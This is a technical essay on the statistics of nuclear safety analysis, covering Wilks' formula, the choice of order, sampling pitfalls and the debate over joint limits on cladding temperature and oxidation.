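The team then draws 59 independent input sets at random, runs the code once with each, and compares the largest peak cladding temperature with the limit, which is 1200 °C in Germany. If one run reaches 1210 °C, the 95/95 claim fails, even if the other 58 are far below the limit.

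A core contains tens of thousands of fuel rods, so the team must also decide which rod's temperature to record. German analysts calculate it for one imaginary "penalized" rod with a pessimistic power profile. Some experts questioned whether this rod is the hottest, so Kloos and Pointner worked out how to include all of the about 2,000 to 3,000 high-power rods. Calculating all these rods in each of 59 runs would take too much computing, so Germany's reactor safety commission formulated a weaker criterion that allows one rod to exceed 1200 °C.

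Kloos and Pointner show that nine runs are then enough if every rod stays below the limit in all nine. By Wilks' formula, nine such runs give 95% confidence that at least 70% of outcomes have no rod above the limit. If rods exceed the limit independently, a 70% chance that none does implies about a 95% chance that at most one does.

The reduction from 59 runs to nine depends on the independence assumption, which is doubtful. All the rods in a run share reactor power, containment pressure and water supply, so an accident that overheats one rod will tend to overheat others. In the extreme case where they all overheat together, nine runs would support only 70% coverage under either criterion.

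### Fourteen teams and the same accident

The OECD comparison, BEMUSE, ran from 2004 to 2010 and involved 14 teams from ten countries. Most used random sampling with Wilks' formula. The exception was the University of Pisa, which estimated uncertainty from past differences between calculations and experiments.

The teams first analysed test L2-5, which simulated a complete pipe break at LOFT, an experimental facility with a real nuclear core. The cladding temperature had two peaks, and ten teams calculated a lower and an upper limit for each. For the first peak, the gap between a team's limits ranged from 138 to 471 K. The upper limits, which a regulator would compare with the criterion, differed between teams by up to 150 K for the first peak and 200 K for the second, and one team's upper limit for the second peak was below the measured temperature.

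The teams did worse at predicting when the accumulators would begin to inject water. Four of the ten upper limits were too low, and a fifth equaled the measured value. A single experiment is a limited test, since one result in 20 may fall outside even a perfect 95% limit. But the four teams missed the same measurement, and Glaeser and colleagues link this to how the teams' codes predicted the falling pressure in the pipes.

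Because the teams had chosen very different input ranges for LOFT, the organisers supplied the common list for Zion, but the results still agreed poorly. Each of the 14 teams reported lower and upper tolerance limits for the peak cladding temperature, and the 14 ranges all overlapped only between 1221 and 1238 K. Their reference calculations, made before any random sampling, already differed by as much as 141 K. Three teams also used only the common inputs and left out uncertainties in the code's models, which narrowed their ranges. This time there was no measurement to compare with, so nobody could tell which team was closest.

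Glaeser and colleagues still judged the methods mature enough for licensing. They pointed out that conservative calculations also vary with who does them, and that teams with different experience can't be expected to agree exactly. I find this only partly reassuring, because a difference of 150 K between two teams' upper limits could decide whether a plant passes, and both limits would be reported as "95/95".

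### How practice can break the sampling conditions

The formula 1 − 0.95^N assumes N independent draws from one distribution. If a team made 59 runs from only 30 different input sets, N would be 30 and the confidence would be 79%.

Latin hypercube sampling breaks the independence assumption less obviously. It divides the distribution of each input into as many equally likely slices as there are runs, and uses every slice exactly once. This spreads the input values more evenly than simple random sampling does, but each draw restricts the others. The effect on the confidence depends on the code. If the temperature depended on only one input and rose steadily with it, one of the 59 runs would always come from the hottest 1/59 of outcomes, so the largest value would always cover more than 98% of outcomes. When many inputs interact, this is no longer guaranteed, and the team can't calculate the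 confidence from Wilks' formula.

A Latin hypercube sample may well give an adequate limit, but the proof of 95% confidence doesn't apply to it. Glaeser and colleagues recommend simple random sampling for tolerance limits. They also warn against importance sampling, in which analysts draw more inputs from one region, because it changes the distribution that the runs represent.

Codes may be more likely to crash under extreme conditions, so crashed runs can lower the confidence well below 95%. If crashes are unrelated to temperature, losing four of 59 runs lowers it only to 94%, and four new random runs restore it. But suppose the code crashes in exactly the hottest 4% of outcomes, and the team keeps drawing new inputs until it has 59 completed runs. The chance that at least one of them reaches the true 95% quantile is then 1 − (0.95/0.96)^59, or 46%. If the code crashed in the hottest 5%,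 the confidence would be zero even with 59 completed runs.

The safest remedy for a crashed run is to find the numerical fault and repeat the run with the same inputs. If that fails, the team should treat each crashed run as hotter than all the completed ones. Glaeser and colleagues make the same assumption when they advise making extra runs. A team that planned 93 runs and lost one can rank the crash as the hottest and use the highest of the other 92 temperatures. The true second-largest value of the 93 can't be higher than this, so the confidence is still at least 95%.

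Teams may also be tempted to make more runs after a bad result. Suppose a plant's true exceedance probability is just over 5%, so it should fail. With 59 runs, it has a 4.85% chance of passing by luck. If one temperature is above the criterion, the team might add 34 runs to make 93 and use the second-largest value. This second attempt adds 2.6 percentage points to the chance of a lucky pass, bringing it to 7.5% and lowering the confidence from 95% to 92.5%. Discarding the first sample and drawing another 59 runs lowers the confidence further, to 90.5%.

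Kloos and Pointner write that the number of runs must increase if a run exceeds the limit, and they calculate the new total from the Clopper-Pearson formula. That total is correct if the team planned it from the start. But a team that looks at 59 results first, and adds more runs only if one exceeds the limit, has two chances to pass, while the formula accounts for only one.

A team can have a second chance if it plans for one in advance and accepts extra runs. For instance, it could make 72 runs and pass if none exceeds the criterion. If exactly one does, it could extend the sample to 98 runs and pass if no others exceed it. The chance of a lucky pass is 2.49% at each stage, for a total of slightly less than 5%. The team should write down this plan and the order of the limit before the first run, so that a reviewer can check that it did not choose the rule after seeing the temperatures.

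### Errors that the confidence does not cover

The confidence level covers only sampling error, not wrong input distributions or errors in the code. Suppose the peak cladding temperature is normally distributed, but the analysts chose input ranges so narrow that the calculated standard deviation is 20% too small. The largest of 59 runs then covers 95% of the real outcomes in only 69% of samples, instead of 95%. Even with thousands of runs and the appropriate higher order, the limit settles at a temperature that covers just 91% of outcomes. In BEMUSE, some teams did choose ranges that were too narrow, relying on expert judgment without enough experience checking the code against experiments.

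The code itself can give a wrong temperature even when every input is right. Mendizábal Sanz writes the true value as the calculated value plus a discrepancy term, which analysts can estimate only from experiments, not by randomly sampling the inputs. Under the 1989 guide, analysts should compare the code with tests at different scales, because most test facilities are much smaller than a reactor. The guide also rejects codes that can't be scaled up if their predictions are too optimistic.

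One such error was already known when the NRC revised the rule. Appendix K had listed the Dougall-Rohsenow formula as acceptable for calculating heat transfer from the cladding to the surrounding steam and water. Later research found that the formula overpredicted heat transfer under some conditions, which can make the calculated cladding temperature too low. The NRC removed it from the list but let existing users keep it, because other pessimistic assumptions in their calculations kept the overall results conservative. A realistic analysis removes most of that pessimism, so an error of the same size matters more.

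The rule requires plants to report errors found later. If corrections or changes to a code alter the calculated peak cladding temperature by more than 50 °F (28 °C), the plant must report this within 30 days. The sizes of multiple changes are added regardless of direction, so a correction of +40 °F and another of −40 °F count as 80 °F. The NRC wanted to know about both because two large errors that cancel still cast doubt on the code.

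## Why repeated sets of 59 runs disagree and what higher orders add

Even teams that avoid all of these errors can report very different limits, because each team draws its own random inputs. To measure this variation, Pál and Makai (2005), in *Statistical considerations on safety analysis*, replaced the reactor code with a random number generator, so that repeating the whole procedure a thousand times took little computing time.

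### A thousand samples from a known distribution

They drew their values from a lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail. The logarithms of the values are normally distributed with a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The lognormal distribution's 95% quantile is 27.73. The largest value in their first sample of 58 was about 45. They then drew 1,000 more samples of 58 and recorded the largest value in each.

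Wilks' formula gives 94.9% confidence for 58 runs, and 949 of the 1,000 maxima exceeded the 95% quantile. The lowest maximum was 22.62, which covers only 89% of the distribution. The highest was 132.27, nearly five times the quantile, and 224 of the maxima were higher than the first sample's maximum of 45.

Pál and Makai were troubled that an analyst who had reported 45 as the safety limit could repeat the analysis and find a higher value more than a fifth of the time. They asked whether this was "the intended outcome" and called for a larger safety margin to compensate.

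The figure of 224 depends mostly on how high the first sample's maximum happened to be. Only 0.45% of the distribution lies above 45, so a new sample of 58 has a 23% chance of containing a higher value. If the first maximum had been 30, which is still above the quantile, about 880 of the 1,000 later samples would have contained a higher value.

Averaged over all possible first samples, a second maximum is higher than the first exactly half the time. Pál and Makai (2013) prove this with an integral in *Remarks on the Statistical Aspects of the Safety Analysis*, but it also follows from symmetry, because the two maxima are independent draws from the same distribution. With n repetitions, the first maximum is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 maxima, so the probability that at least k repetitions give a higher maximum is 1 − k/(n + 1). A team that repeated its analysis ten times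 would have a 10 in 11 chance of finding at least one higher limit.

The 2013 paper used samples of 59, and 234 of the 1,000 maxima exceeded the first. It argued that the method fails a basic requirement of repeatability, which is that a second analysis should give more or less the same limits.

If two teams calculate a limit in the same way from separate random samples of the same size, the second team's limit will be higher half the time. This holds for any limit on a continuous quantity, including one based on the mean and standard deviation, and a larger safety margin wouldn't change it. If each team made a million runs, the second limit would still be higher half the time, but probably by a fraction of a degree. The 50% figure therefore doesn't show whether the disagreement matters, which depends on how large the differences are and whether they can change the verdict on a plant.

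Repeated samples from the same distribution can give opposite results against the same acceptance criterion. In their 2005 paper, Pál and Makai drew four samples of 100 values from one lognormal distribution and used the largest value in each as the upper limit. The four limits were 33.25, 38.28, 35.88 and 53.05. With an acceptance criterion of 40, the first three samples would pass and the fourth would fail. The fourth result is wrong, because only 0.9% of the distribution lies above 40 and a 95/95 rule allows 5%.

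As an alternative, they proposed the sign test, which counts the runs on each side of the criterion. With one output and exact binomial limits, it always gives the same verdict as Wilks' method, so its verdicts are no more repeatable. The acceptance table in the 2005 paper also relies on a normal approximation that is slightly too lenient. The table accepts two exceedances in 110 runs, which gives an exact confidence of 91.7%, but 95% confidence with two exceedances requires 124 runs.

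Pál and Makai also object that the result of 59 runs isn't unique. The largest value is a 95/95 limit, but it is also a limit with 98% coverage and 70% confidence. Both descriptions are correct, and a regulator avoids ambiguity by naming the two percentages in advance.

### Using a value further down the list

The largest of 59 values varies so much between sets because it depends on a single extreme run. The second or third largest varies less, but it is also lower, so a team needs more runs to use it as a 95/95 limit.

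Let q again be the true 95% quantile. The k-th largest value reaches q exactly when at least k runs reach q. Each run does so with probability 0.05, independently of the others, so the number of runs that reach q follows a binomial distribution. The limit is too low if at most k − 1 runs reach q, which has probability

risk = Σ C(N, j) × 0.05^j × 0.95^(N−j), summed over j from 0 to k − 1

Here C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j runs out of N. The confidence is 1 minus the risk. At first order only the j = 0 term remains, so the risk is 0.95^N, as before.

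At second order, the risk is the sum of two terms. With 93 runs it is 4.998%, just under the 5% limit, and with 92 runs it is 5.2%. The third order adds the chance that exactly two runs reach q. For 124 runs, the three terms are 0.17%, 1.13% and 3.65%, which total 4.95%.

The table gives the smallest sample size for each of the first five orders. The last column gives the chance that a design with a true exceedance probability of 1% passes.

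| Order of the limit | Runs | Confidence | Mean coverage | A 1% design passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 95.15% | 98.3% | 55% |
| 2 | 93 | 95.00% | 97.9% | 76% |
| 3 | 124 | 95.05% | 97.6% | 87% |
| 4 | 153 | 95.06% | 97.4% | 93% |
| 5 | 181 | 95.08% | 97.3% | 96% |

The extra runs bring the limit closer to the quantile it is meant to bound. They don't make the 95/95 statement more reliable, because the confidence is about the same in every row. A limit of order k leaves k of the N + 1 blocks of outcomes above it, so the mean coverage is 1 − k/(N + 1), which falls slowly towards 95% as the order rises.

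These changes in coverage look small, but they greatly affect whether a good design passes. A design with a 1% exceedance probability is five times better than the rule requires. At first order it passes only if all 59 runs stay below the criterion, which happens 55% of the time. At third order it can have two exceedances in 124 runs and still pass. (Mendizábal Sanz tabulates the chance that such a design fails. Above first order his figures differ from the exact binomial values by less than half a percentage point.)

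The last column also gives a more useful measure of repeatability than the comparison of maxima. Two teams that independently analyze the same 1% design at first order reach opposite verdicts 49% of the time, close to the 50% expected from coin tosses. They disagree 22% of the time at third order and 7% at fifth order.

The gains shrink as the order rises. Each increase in order takes about 30 more runs, but the first adds 21 percentage points to the chance of passing and the fourth adds only three. Glaeser and colleagues recommend 150 to 200 runs when a limit may come close to the criterion, which is enough for a limit of third to fifth order.

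Making more runs without changing the order lowers a design's chance of passing, because each extra run is another opportunity to exceed the criterion. If a team makes 76 runs and still uses the largest value, the 1% design passes only 47% of the time. With 92 runs, the chance falls to 40%. With 93, the team can use the second-largest value, and the chance rises to 76%. Spare computing time therefore helps an applicant little unless it allows enough runs to reach the next order.

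A higher order can give a higher limit in a particular case. Suppose one team uses the largest of 59 runs and another uses the second largest of 93. The second team's limit is higher only if the two highest results of all 152 runs are both its own, and the probability of that is 93/152 × 92/151, or 37%. Mendizábal Sanz compares limits in this way and finds that the largest of 59 is the most conservative of the first three orders.

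### Tests on known distributions and reactor codes

Wilks' formula is a theorem, so simulations can't refute it, but they can show whether a real code and its random inputs meet the theorem's conditions, and by how many degrees the limits vary between repeated sets of runs.

Mui and Kozlowski (2017), in *Confirmation of Wilks' Method with TRACE Modeling of BWR Spray Cooling*, used the NRC's TRACE code to model a Swedish experiment in which water sprays cooled 64 electrically heated rods that imitated a fuel assembly. They varied 31 inputs and made 1,000 runs with uniform input distributions and another 1,000 with normal ones. The 95th percentile of peak cladding temperature was 1054 °C for the uniform runs and 1065 °C for the normal runs. They then drew 1,000 random sets of each size from each pool of runs and counted how many gave a limit above that pool's 95th percentile.

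| Order | Runs in each set | Sets that worked, uniform inputs | Sets that worked, normal inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 949 | 948 |
| 2 | 93 | 955 | 958 |
| 3 | 124 | 956 | 965 |

Mui and Kozlowski conclude that the theorem holds in every case. Both first-order counts are just below their requirement of 950, but by far less than the random variation in such a count, which has a standard deviation of about seven.

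Higher orders also seem more reliable in these counts, which the theorem doesn't predict. The finite pool probably explains this. If no set contained the same run twice, a set of 124 used up an eighth of the pool and resembled it more closely than 124 independent runs would. The expected counts would then be about 956, 957 and 960, close to those observed. In that case, the small rise comes from the design of the test and wouldn't carry over to a real analysis, where the supply of possible runs is unlimited.

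They see no benefit from higher orders in licensing because, they argue, an applicant must show that even the most extreme value meets the criterion. The 95/95 standard doesn't require this, since a second-order limit also satisfies it. The order matters for a plant whose hottest runs come close to the criterion. It would hardly matter in their own example, where the hottest of all 2,000 runs reached 1173 °C and would have met a criterion of 1204 °C.

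Lee, Chung and colleagues (2014) reached the opposite conclusion after simulating a large-break accident 3,500 times. That was enough runs to read the 95% quantile almost directly from the sorted results, and they compared it with the limits from Wilks' formula. The limits had the expected 5% risk of falling below the quantile. But the first-order limit varied from sample to sample by as much as "the uncertainty value itself", and they advised using an order above the second.

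Such a large fluctuation is to be expected. If the outcomes are normal, for example, 90% of first-order limits lie between 1.65 and 3.13 standard deviations above the mean. This range is about 1.5 standard deviations wide, nearly the distance from the mean to the 95% quantile (1.64). At fourth order the range is 1.65 to 2.37, about half as wide.

The 3,500 runs took two weeks on a cluster of 14 PCs. If all the machines were busy throughout, each run took about 1.3 hours, so the cluster could have finished 59 runs in about 6 hours and the 181 needed for a fifth-order limit in about 17. The extra computing takes less than a day at that speed, but the choice is harder with a slower code or a plant that has dozens of accident scenarios to analyze.

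At Idaho National Laboratory, Hallee and Metzroth (2017, *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*) tested the formula on a standard normal distribution, whose 95% quantile is 1.645. The limits averaged 2.313 at first order, 2.115 at second, 2.034 at third, 1.989 at fourth and 1.954 at fifth.

They express the differences as percentage errors, 40.6% at first order and 20.9% at fourth. These are percentages of the distance from the mean to the true quantile, so they look much larger than they would as percentages of the temperature. If peak cladding temperature is normally distributed with a mean of 933 °C and a standard deviation of 62 °C, the values from the ten invented runs, the true quantile is 1035 °C, the average first-order limit is 1076 °C and the average fourth-order limit is 1056 °C. The average first-order limit is therefore about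 41 degrees too high, or 4% of the temperature.

One percentile in their results is wrong. They place the first-order average of 2.313 at the 99.97th percentile of the distribution, but the normal distribution function at 2.313 is 0.9896, so it lies at the 98.96th. In the same table, they correctly place the higher average limit for 90 runs, 2.471, at the 99.32nd percentile, which would be impossible if the lower value were at the 99.97th. The printed figure implies that only 0.03% of outcomes lie above a typical first-order limit, when the share is about 1%.

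(The corrected 98.96% is still a little above the mean coverage of 98.3%. It is the coverage of the average limit, while 98.3% is the average of the coverages. An unusually low limit loses more coverage than an equally unusual high one gains, so the second figure is smaller.)

Hallee and Metzroth recommended the fourth order, with 153 runs, for future safety analyses with the SASQUATCH code. An older program at the laboratory used 1,200 runs and a method that assumes a known distribution, and its error was only about 3% in either direction. Hallee and Metzroth accepted a limit that was on average 21% too high, on their scale, to make about an eighth as many runs. *Wilks' formula applied to computational tools*, a 2019 paper from Sandia National Laboratories, also checks the formula analytically and by simulation, and discusses when an analyst may need a higher order.

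### Why the team must choose the order first

Each of the five orders in the table gives a valid 95/95 limit, but only if the team chooses which one to use before seeing any results. Extending a failed set of 59 runs to 93 and using the second-largest value already lowers the confidence to 92.5%. A team that fails again might go on to the third largest of 124 runs, the fourth largest of 153 and then the fifth largest of 181.

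Each further attempt adds one to two percentage points to the chance that a plant with a true exceedance probability just over 5% passes by luck. After all five attempts, that chance is 11.7%, so the actual confidence is 88.3%, although each of the five limits would be valid on its own.

Making all 181 runs at the start doesn't raise the confidence if the team then calculates the five limits from the first 59 runs, the first 93 and so on, and reports the lowest. The plant passes with the same samples as before, so the confidence is still 88.3%.

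A team can safely switch from the largest value to the second largest after seeing the results if it fixed the number of runs at 93 in advance, because the second largest of 93 was already a valid limit. It can't switch to the third largest, which falls below q in 15% of samples and so gives only 85% confidence. The number of runs determines the highest order a team may use, so the results must not influence how many runs the team makes.

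A reviewer also needs to know that the reported sample was the only one taken. Mendizábal Sanz points out that a licensing value calculated from a random sample is itself random, and that trying another sample after a failure would invalidate the analysis. If a team ran ten sets of 59 runs and submitted only the best, a plant with an exceedance probability of just over 5% would have a 39% chance of passing.

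The submitted runs would look normal, so the reviewer has to control how the team produced them. Computers generate "random" inputs from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same inputs. Mendizábal Sanz suggests that the regulator either impose the seed or check that it came from an automatic process that the analyst couldn't influence. A fixed seed lets the reviewer repeat the runs and prevents the team from picking a favourable sample, though an honest team may still draw an unlucky one.

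### Scatter as a safety margin

Mendizábal Sanz, writing from the regulator's side, lists the scatter among the merits of Wilks' method. Order statistics vary more than most other estimates of a quantile, so the limits tend to come out closer to the acceptance criterion. An applicant who wants to be reasonably sure of passing must therefore build in more real margin, which gives the regulator extra caution beyond what the rules require. At first order, a design has a 95% chance of passing only if its true probability of exceeding the criterion is below 0.09%, less than a fiftieth of the 5% allowed by the 95/95 standard. At fifth order, the probability only has to be below about 1.1%.

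He also gives the analyst's reply that the same scatter is a weakness, because a more efficient method would give better knowledge of the quantile. The regulator also needs that knowledge.

The reply seems the stronger argument, because first-order limits scatter both too low and too high. In one sample out of a thousand, the largest of 59 runs covers less than 89% of outcomes. For the third largest of 124, that figure is 91.3%, so even the worst third-order limits fall short by less. A bad design with a true exceedance probability of 10%, twice what the rule allows, passes 0.2% of the time at first order and about 0.004% of the time at fifth. Using a first-order limit instead of a higher-order one therefore means rejecting more good designs and also accepting more bad ones.

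The extra margin is also uneven. Two identical plants can receive limits 50 degrees apart, and the one with the higher limit may have to reduce its power for no physical reason. A regulator who considers 95/95 too weak could tighten the standard equally for every applicant by asking for 99% coverage, which takes at least 299 runs, or by lowering the temperature criterion.

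## The dispute since 2002 over testing several safety limits together

The US rule limits two outputs besides peak cladding temperature, so a run can meet the temperature limit and still fail. Since 2002 analysts have disagreed about how many runs a team needs when a plant must meet all three limits. The correct number is 59, 124 or 244, depending on exactly what the team wants to claim.

### The three limits

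The first limit is the familiar one, a peak cladding temperature of at most 2200 °F (1204 °C).

Under the second limit, oxidation may consume no more than 17% of the original cladding thickness at any point. Steam turns the hot metal into a brittle oxide, and badly oxidized cladding can break when cold water reaches it.

The third limits hydrogen, which the same reaction releases and which can burn. The total must not exceed 1% of the amount that would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted. Since the hydrogen is proportional to the metal consumed, analysts usually calculate core-wide oxidation, the share of all this cladding that reacts, and compare it with 1%. (The rule also requires that the core keep a coolable shape and that cooling continue in the long term, but neither is a single number that analysts can read from a run.)

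Suppose each of the three outputs stays within its limit in exactly 95% of outcomes. If the same 5% of outcomes break all three limits, 95% of outcomes meet all three. But if no outcome breaks more than one limit, the failures add up to 15%, and only 85% of outcomes meet all three. If the outputs are independent, the figure is 0.95³, or about 85.7%.

The overlap probably lies between these extremes. Hot cladding oxidizes faster, so a run with a high peak temperature tends to have high oxidation too. But oxidation also depends on time, so a run that stays moderately hot for many minutes can end with more oxide than one with a brief, higher peak. Nobody knows the exact overlap before making the runs.

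The rule requires a high probability that "the criteria would not be exceeded". An applicant can read this as applying to each criterion separately or to all of them together in the same accident.

### Wald's procedure of 1943

Wilks' method sorts the runs by the size of their output, but runs with three outputs have no single order, because one run may be the hottest and another the most oxidized. Abraham Wald solved this problem two years after Wilks' paper by dealing with the outputs one at a time.

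Suppose a team makes 59 runs and the three below are the most severe. The values are invented, and the other 56 runs are lower in all three outputs.

| Run | Peak temperature | Local oxidation | Core-wide oxidation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1104 °C | 6.2% | 0.33% |
| B | 1071 °C | 5.4% | 0.41% |
| C | 1062 °C | 5.0% | 0.36% |

For upper limits only, the procedure has three steps:

1. Take the highest temperature of all 59 runs, 1104 °C, as the temperature limit. Remove run A, which set it.
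2. Take the largest local oxidation among the remaining 58 runs, 5.4%, as the second limit. Remove run B.
3. Take the largest core-wide oxidation among the remaining 57 runs, 0.36%, as the third limit.

The limits define a joint tolerance region, which contains every outcome below 1104 °C, 5.4% and 0.36% at once. Run A's local oxidation of 6.2% does not affect the second limit because run A had already been removed from the sample.

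The number of runs follows from the blocks of outcomes used to prove Wilks' theorem. Sorted by temperature, the 59 runs divide the possible outcomes into 60 blocks that each hold the same share on average, and the first limit excludes one block. The other 58 runs are a random sample of the outcomes below 1104 °C. Sorted by local oxidation, they divide those outcomes into 59 blocks, and the second limit excludes one. The third limit excludes one of the 58 blocks that remain. Average coverage is therefore 59/60 × 58/59 × 57/58 = 57/60, or 95%.

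This argument doesn't depend on how the outputs are related. Three outputs leave three blocks outside the region, just as a third-order limit on a single output does, so the coverage has the same beta distribution. One output therefore requires 59 runs, two require 93 and three require 124, the same numbers as for first-, second- and third-order limits on a single output.

With 59 runs and three outputs, the region covers less than 95% of outcomes whenever a binomial count with 59 trials and probability 0.05 comes to two or less. The risk is

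0.95^59 + 59 × 0.05 × 0.95^58 + 1711 × 0.05² × 0.95^57

The three terms are 4.85%, 15.06% and 22.98%, which add up to 42.9%. The confidence is therefore only 57.1%, even though the average coverage is 95%. At 95% confidence, the team's 59 runs support a joint coverage of just under 90%.

Setting both an upper and a lower limit on each output cuts off twice as many blocks as setting only one. With three outputs, six blocks lie outside the limits, and reaching 95% confidence takes 208 runs. Pál and Makai gave 207 in 2002, which yields 94.93% confidence.

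The limits depend on the order in which the team takes the outputs, as Wald himself acknowledged. If the team starts with core-wide oxidation, that limit becomes 0.41% and run B is removed from the sample. Run A then sets the local oxidation limit at 6.2%. Only run C and the 56 milder runs are left to set the temperature limit, which is now 1062 °C instead of 1104 °C. Both orders give regions with the same confidence, so the team must choose the order before it sees the results.

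The team could also remove no runs and use the three plain maxima, 1104 °C, 6.2% and 0.41%. This is safe, because the resulting region contains Wald's region whichever order the team uses. But Pál and Makai pointed out that the exact confidence then depends on how the outputs are related. With 59 runs, it is 57.1% if high values of different outputs never occur in the same run, only slightly higher at 58.3% if the outputs are independent, and 95.15% if they all rise and fall together.

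### The exchange from 2002 to 2014

Pál and Makai, at the KFKI Atomic Energy Research Institute in Budapest, began their work after someone remarked that a limited number of runs is enough to determine the safe range of a plant's outputs. They wanted to know how many runs are needed when the outputs depend on each other. In *Statistical aspects of best estimate method—I*, Guba, Makai and Pál (2003) presented the question to a nuclear audience and derived the number of runs needed for a given tolerance level. They reformulated Wald's procedure, which gives 124 runs for upper limits on three outputs.

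Pál and Makai also warned in the 2002 preprint against testing each output separately. They drew 100 pairs of values from a normal distribution with two outputs and a correlation of 0.1. A pair was acceptable if both values lay within two standard deviations of the mean. Four pairs failed, but each output failed only twice. At 95% confidence, two failures in 100 give a lower bound of 93.8% on the probability that an output is acceptable, while four failures give a lower bound of 91.1% for the pair. An analyst who tested each output separately would have reported 93.8% for both and missed the 91.1% for the pair.

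In another sample of 100, with a correlation of 0.7, two pairs failed. One output had failed once and the other twice, so testing them jointly gave no worse a result than testing the worse one alone.

Pál and Makai concluded that separate tests are dangerous when outputs are correlated, and in 2005 and again in 2013 they recommended separate tests only for independent outputs. Their own samples suggest that the danger comes instead from failing to combine the results of separate tests. Each of the two outputs has a 4.6% chance of being unacceptable. The chance that at least one is unacceptable is 8.9% if the outputs are independent, but only 4.6% if they are perfectly correlated. Positive correlation therefore narrows the gap between separate and joint results. Separate tests of independent outputs are safe only if the analyst then combines the two probabilities.

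Wallis responded to the Hungarian paper in the three-page *Contribution to the paper 'Statistical aspects of best estimate method-1'* (2003), and the Hungarian group replied. The alternative is easier to follow in the longer paper published a year later.

Nutt and Wallis (2004), in *Evaluation of nuclear safety from the outputs of computer codes*, started from regulations that set a separate criterion for each output. On this reading, a team has to cover 95% of the temperatures, 95% of the local oxidation values and 95% of the core-wide values, but these need not be the same 95% of outcomes. Nutt and Wallis called this approach "bracketing" and asked how likely N runs are to achieve it for every output at once.

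The confidence that all three limits hold together depends on how the outputs are correlated. With 59 runs, the largest temperature reaches its 95% quantile in 95.15% of samples, as does the largest value of each oxidation output. If the three outputs rise and fall together, the limits all hold or all fail, so the joint confidence is also 95.15%. It is 0.9515³, or 86.1%, if the outputs are independent, and 86.0% if high values never coincide. A team that doesn't know the correlation needs 80 runs for 95% confidence in all three limits at once.

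Nutt and Wallis contrasted bracketing with the coverage approach, in which a stated share of outcomes must lie inside all the limits together. For two outputs, they found that the confidence of meeting this requirement also depends on how the outputs are correlated. At one extreme, a run that is high in one output is always high in the other, and the confidence is the same as for a single output, 95.15% with 59 runs. At the other extreme, no run is high in both, and Wald's formula gives 80.1% for the same number of runs. They checked both of their formulations against Monte Carlo simulations.

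This approach depends on the correlation among extreme values, which analysts don't know in advance. They can't estimate it well from 59 runs, because only about three values of each output lie above its 95% quantile. Wald's 124 runs give the required confidence whatever the correlation. But if the regulator wants 95% for each output separately, Wald's procedure meets a stricter requirement than the regulator set.

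Analysts who know the joint distribution of the outputs can get higher confidence from the same number of runs, but they lose this gain if the distribution they assume is wrong. Pál and Makai compared Wald's distribution-free procedure with one for normally distributed outputs, using two outputs, each with an upper and a lower limit. With 100 runs, Wald's procedure gave 74% confidence in 95% joint coverage. The normal procedure set limits 2.5 standard deviations from the mean, which is about where the extremes of 100 normal values fall on average. It gave 91% confidence when the correlation between the outputs was 0.1 and 99% when it was 0.9.

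Orechwa (2005), in *Comments on ‘Evaluation of nuclear safety from the outputs of computer codes’*, responded to Nutt and Wallis' paper in the same journal. In 2006 Wallis published a paper on the probability that a code's output will meet a set of evaluation criteria. Makai commented on it, and Wallis (2007) answered him in *Reply to M. Makai's comments on my paper*. By then the subject had shifted from limits computed from the runs to criteria fixed beforehand. Pál and Makai had made the same shift in 2005, when they recommended the sign test.

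Sermer, Hoppe and colleagues, a Canadian group, raised a different objection in *Statistical Foundation for Decision Making in Nuclear Safety–Related Problems* (2014). They asked what can be inferred about the real reactor from a tolerance limit. Methods based on order statistics assume that the simulated responses are identical to an actual plant's, although the code and its inputs are imperfect.

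Their solution separates the random variation of the true quantities from the errors of the code and derives limits for the true values. On test problems and real operating data, it gave substantially larger operating and safety margins than existing methods. But analysts must first assume a model of how the calculated and true values are related, which Wilks' and Wald's methods do not require. The objection applies equally to one output or three, and to 59 runs or 124.

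### Four claims and one set of runs

Much of the disagreement comes from treating four different claims as one. The table applies each of them to the 59 invented runs.

| Claim | Runs needed for 95/95 with three outputs | What the 59 runs support |
|---|---|---|
| Each output has its own upper limit | 59 | 95% coverage with 95% confidence, for each limit by itself |
| All outputs lie within a region computed from the runs | 124 | 95% joint coverage with 57% confidence |
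| All outputs meet limits fixed in advance | 59 | 95% joint coverage with 95% confidence |
| Separate calculations, one for each limit, support a joint statement | 244 for each limit | With 59 runs for each limit, 85% joint coverage with 85% confidence |

The team reports three separate limits of 1104 °C, 6.2% and 0.41%. Each is an ordinary first-order limit whose validity doesn't depend on the other two outputs. But the team has no 95/95 statement about an accident as a whole, because even if each limit covers 95% of outcomes, up to 15% could lie outside at least one of them.

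With 59 runs, Wald's region of 1104 °C, 5.4% and 0.36% covers at least 95% of outcomes with 57% confidence. A team that wants to state limits on all three quantities jointly at 95/95 has to plan on 124 runs from the start.

**Fixed limits.** The sign test ignores the size of each output. Pál and Makai count a run as a success if every output is within its regulatory limit and as a failure otherwise. A run that breaks all three limits is one failure, the same as a run that breaks one. In their notation, each output contributes a factor of 1 if it is below its limit and 0 if it is above, and the run's score is the product of the factors. (The name refers to the sign of the difference between the limit and the output.)

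Each run now has only two possible results, so the number of successes follows a binomial distribution however many limits there are. If all 59 runs succeed, the Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the probability of breaking at least one limit is 4.95%. All 59 of the invented runs are below 1204 °C, 17% and 1%, so the team can claim with 95% confidence that at least 95% of outcomes meet all three limits.

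This is consistent with the 57% for Wald's region, even though both figures describe joint coverage and come from the same runs, because they apply to different regions. The regulator's limits existed before the sample and lie well above every run. Wald's limits are set at the most extreme runs, so they enclose fewer outcomes, and the team needs more evidence to show that they enclose 95%.

The team can also apply the sign test to other limits, provided that nobody chose them by looking at the sample. If the regulator later tightens the limits to 1150 °C, 10% and 0.5% for reasons unrelated to the sample, all 59 runs still succeed and the joint claim holds for the new limits. But if the team proposes new limits just above its own maxima, those limits depend on the sample, and the confidence may again be as low as 57%.

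When no run breaks any limit, testing each criterion separately gives the same result as the sign test. If the largest temperature and the largest value of each oxidation measure are within their limits, every run meets all three limits. A team planning to make three separate claims from one set of 59 runs can therefore make the stronger joint claim without extra work.

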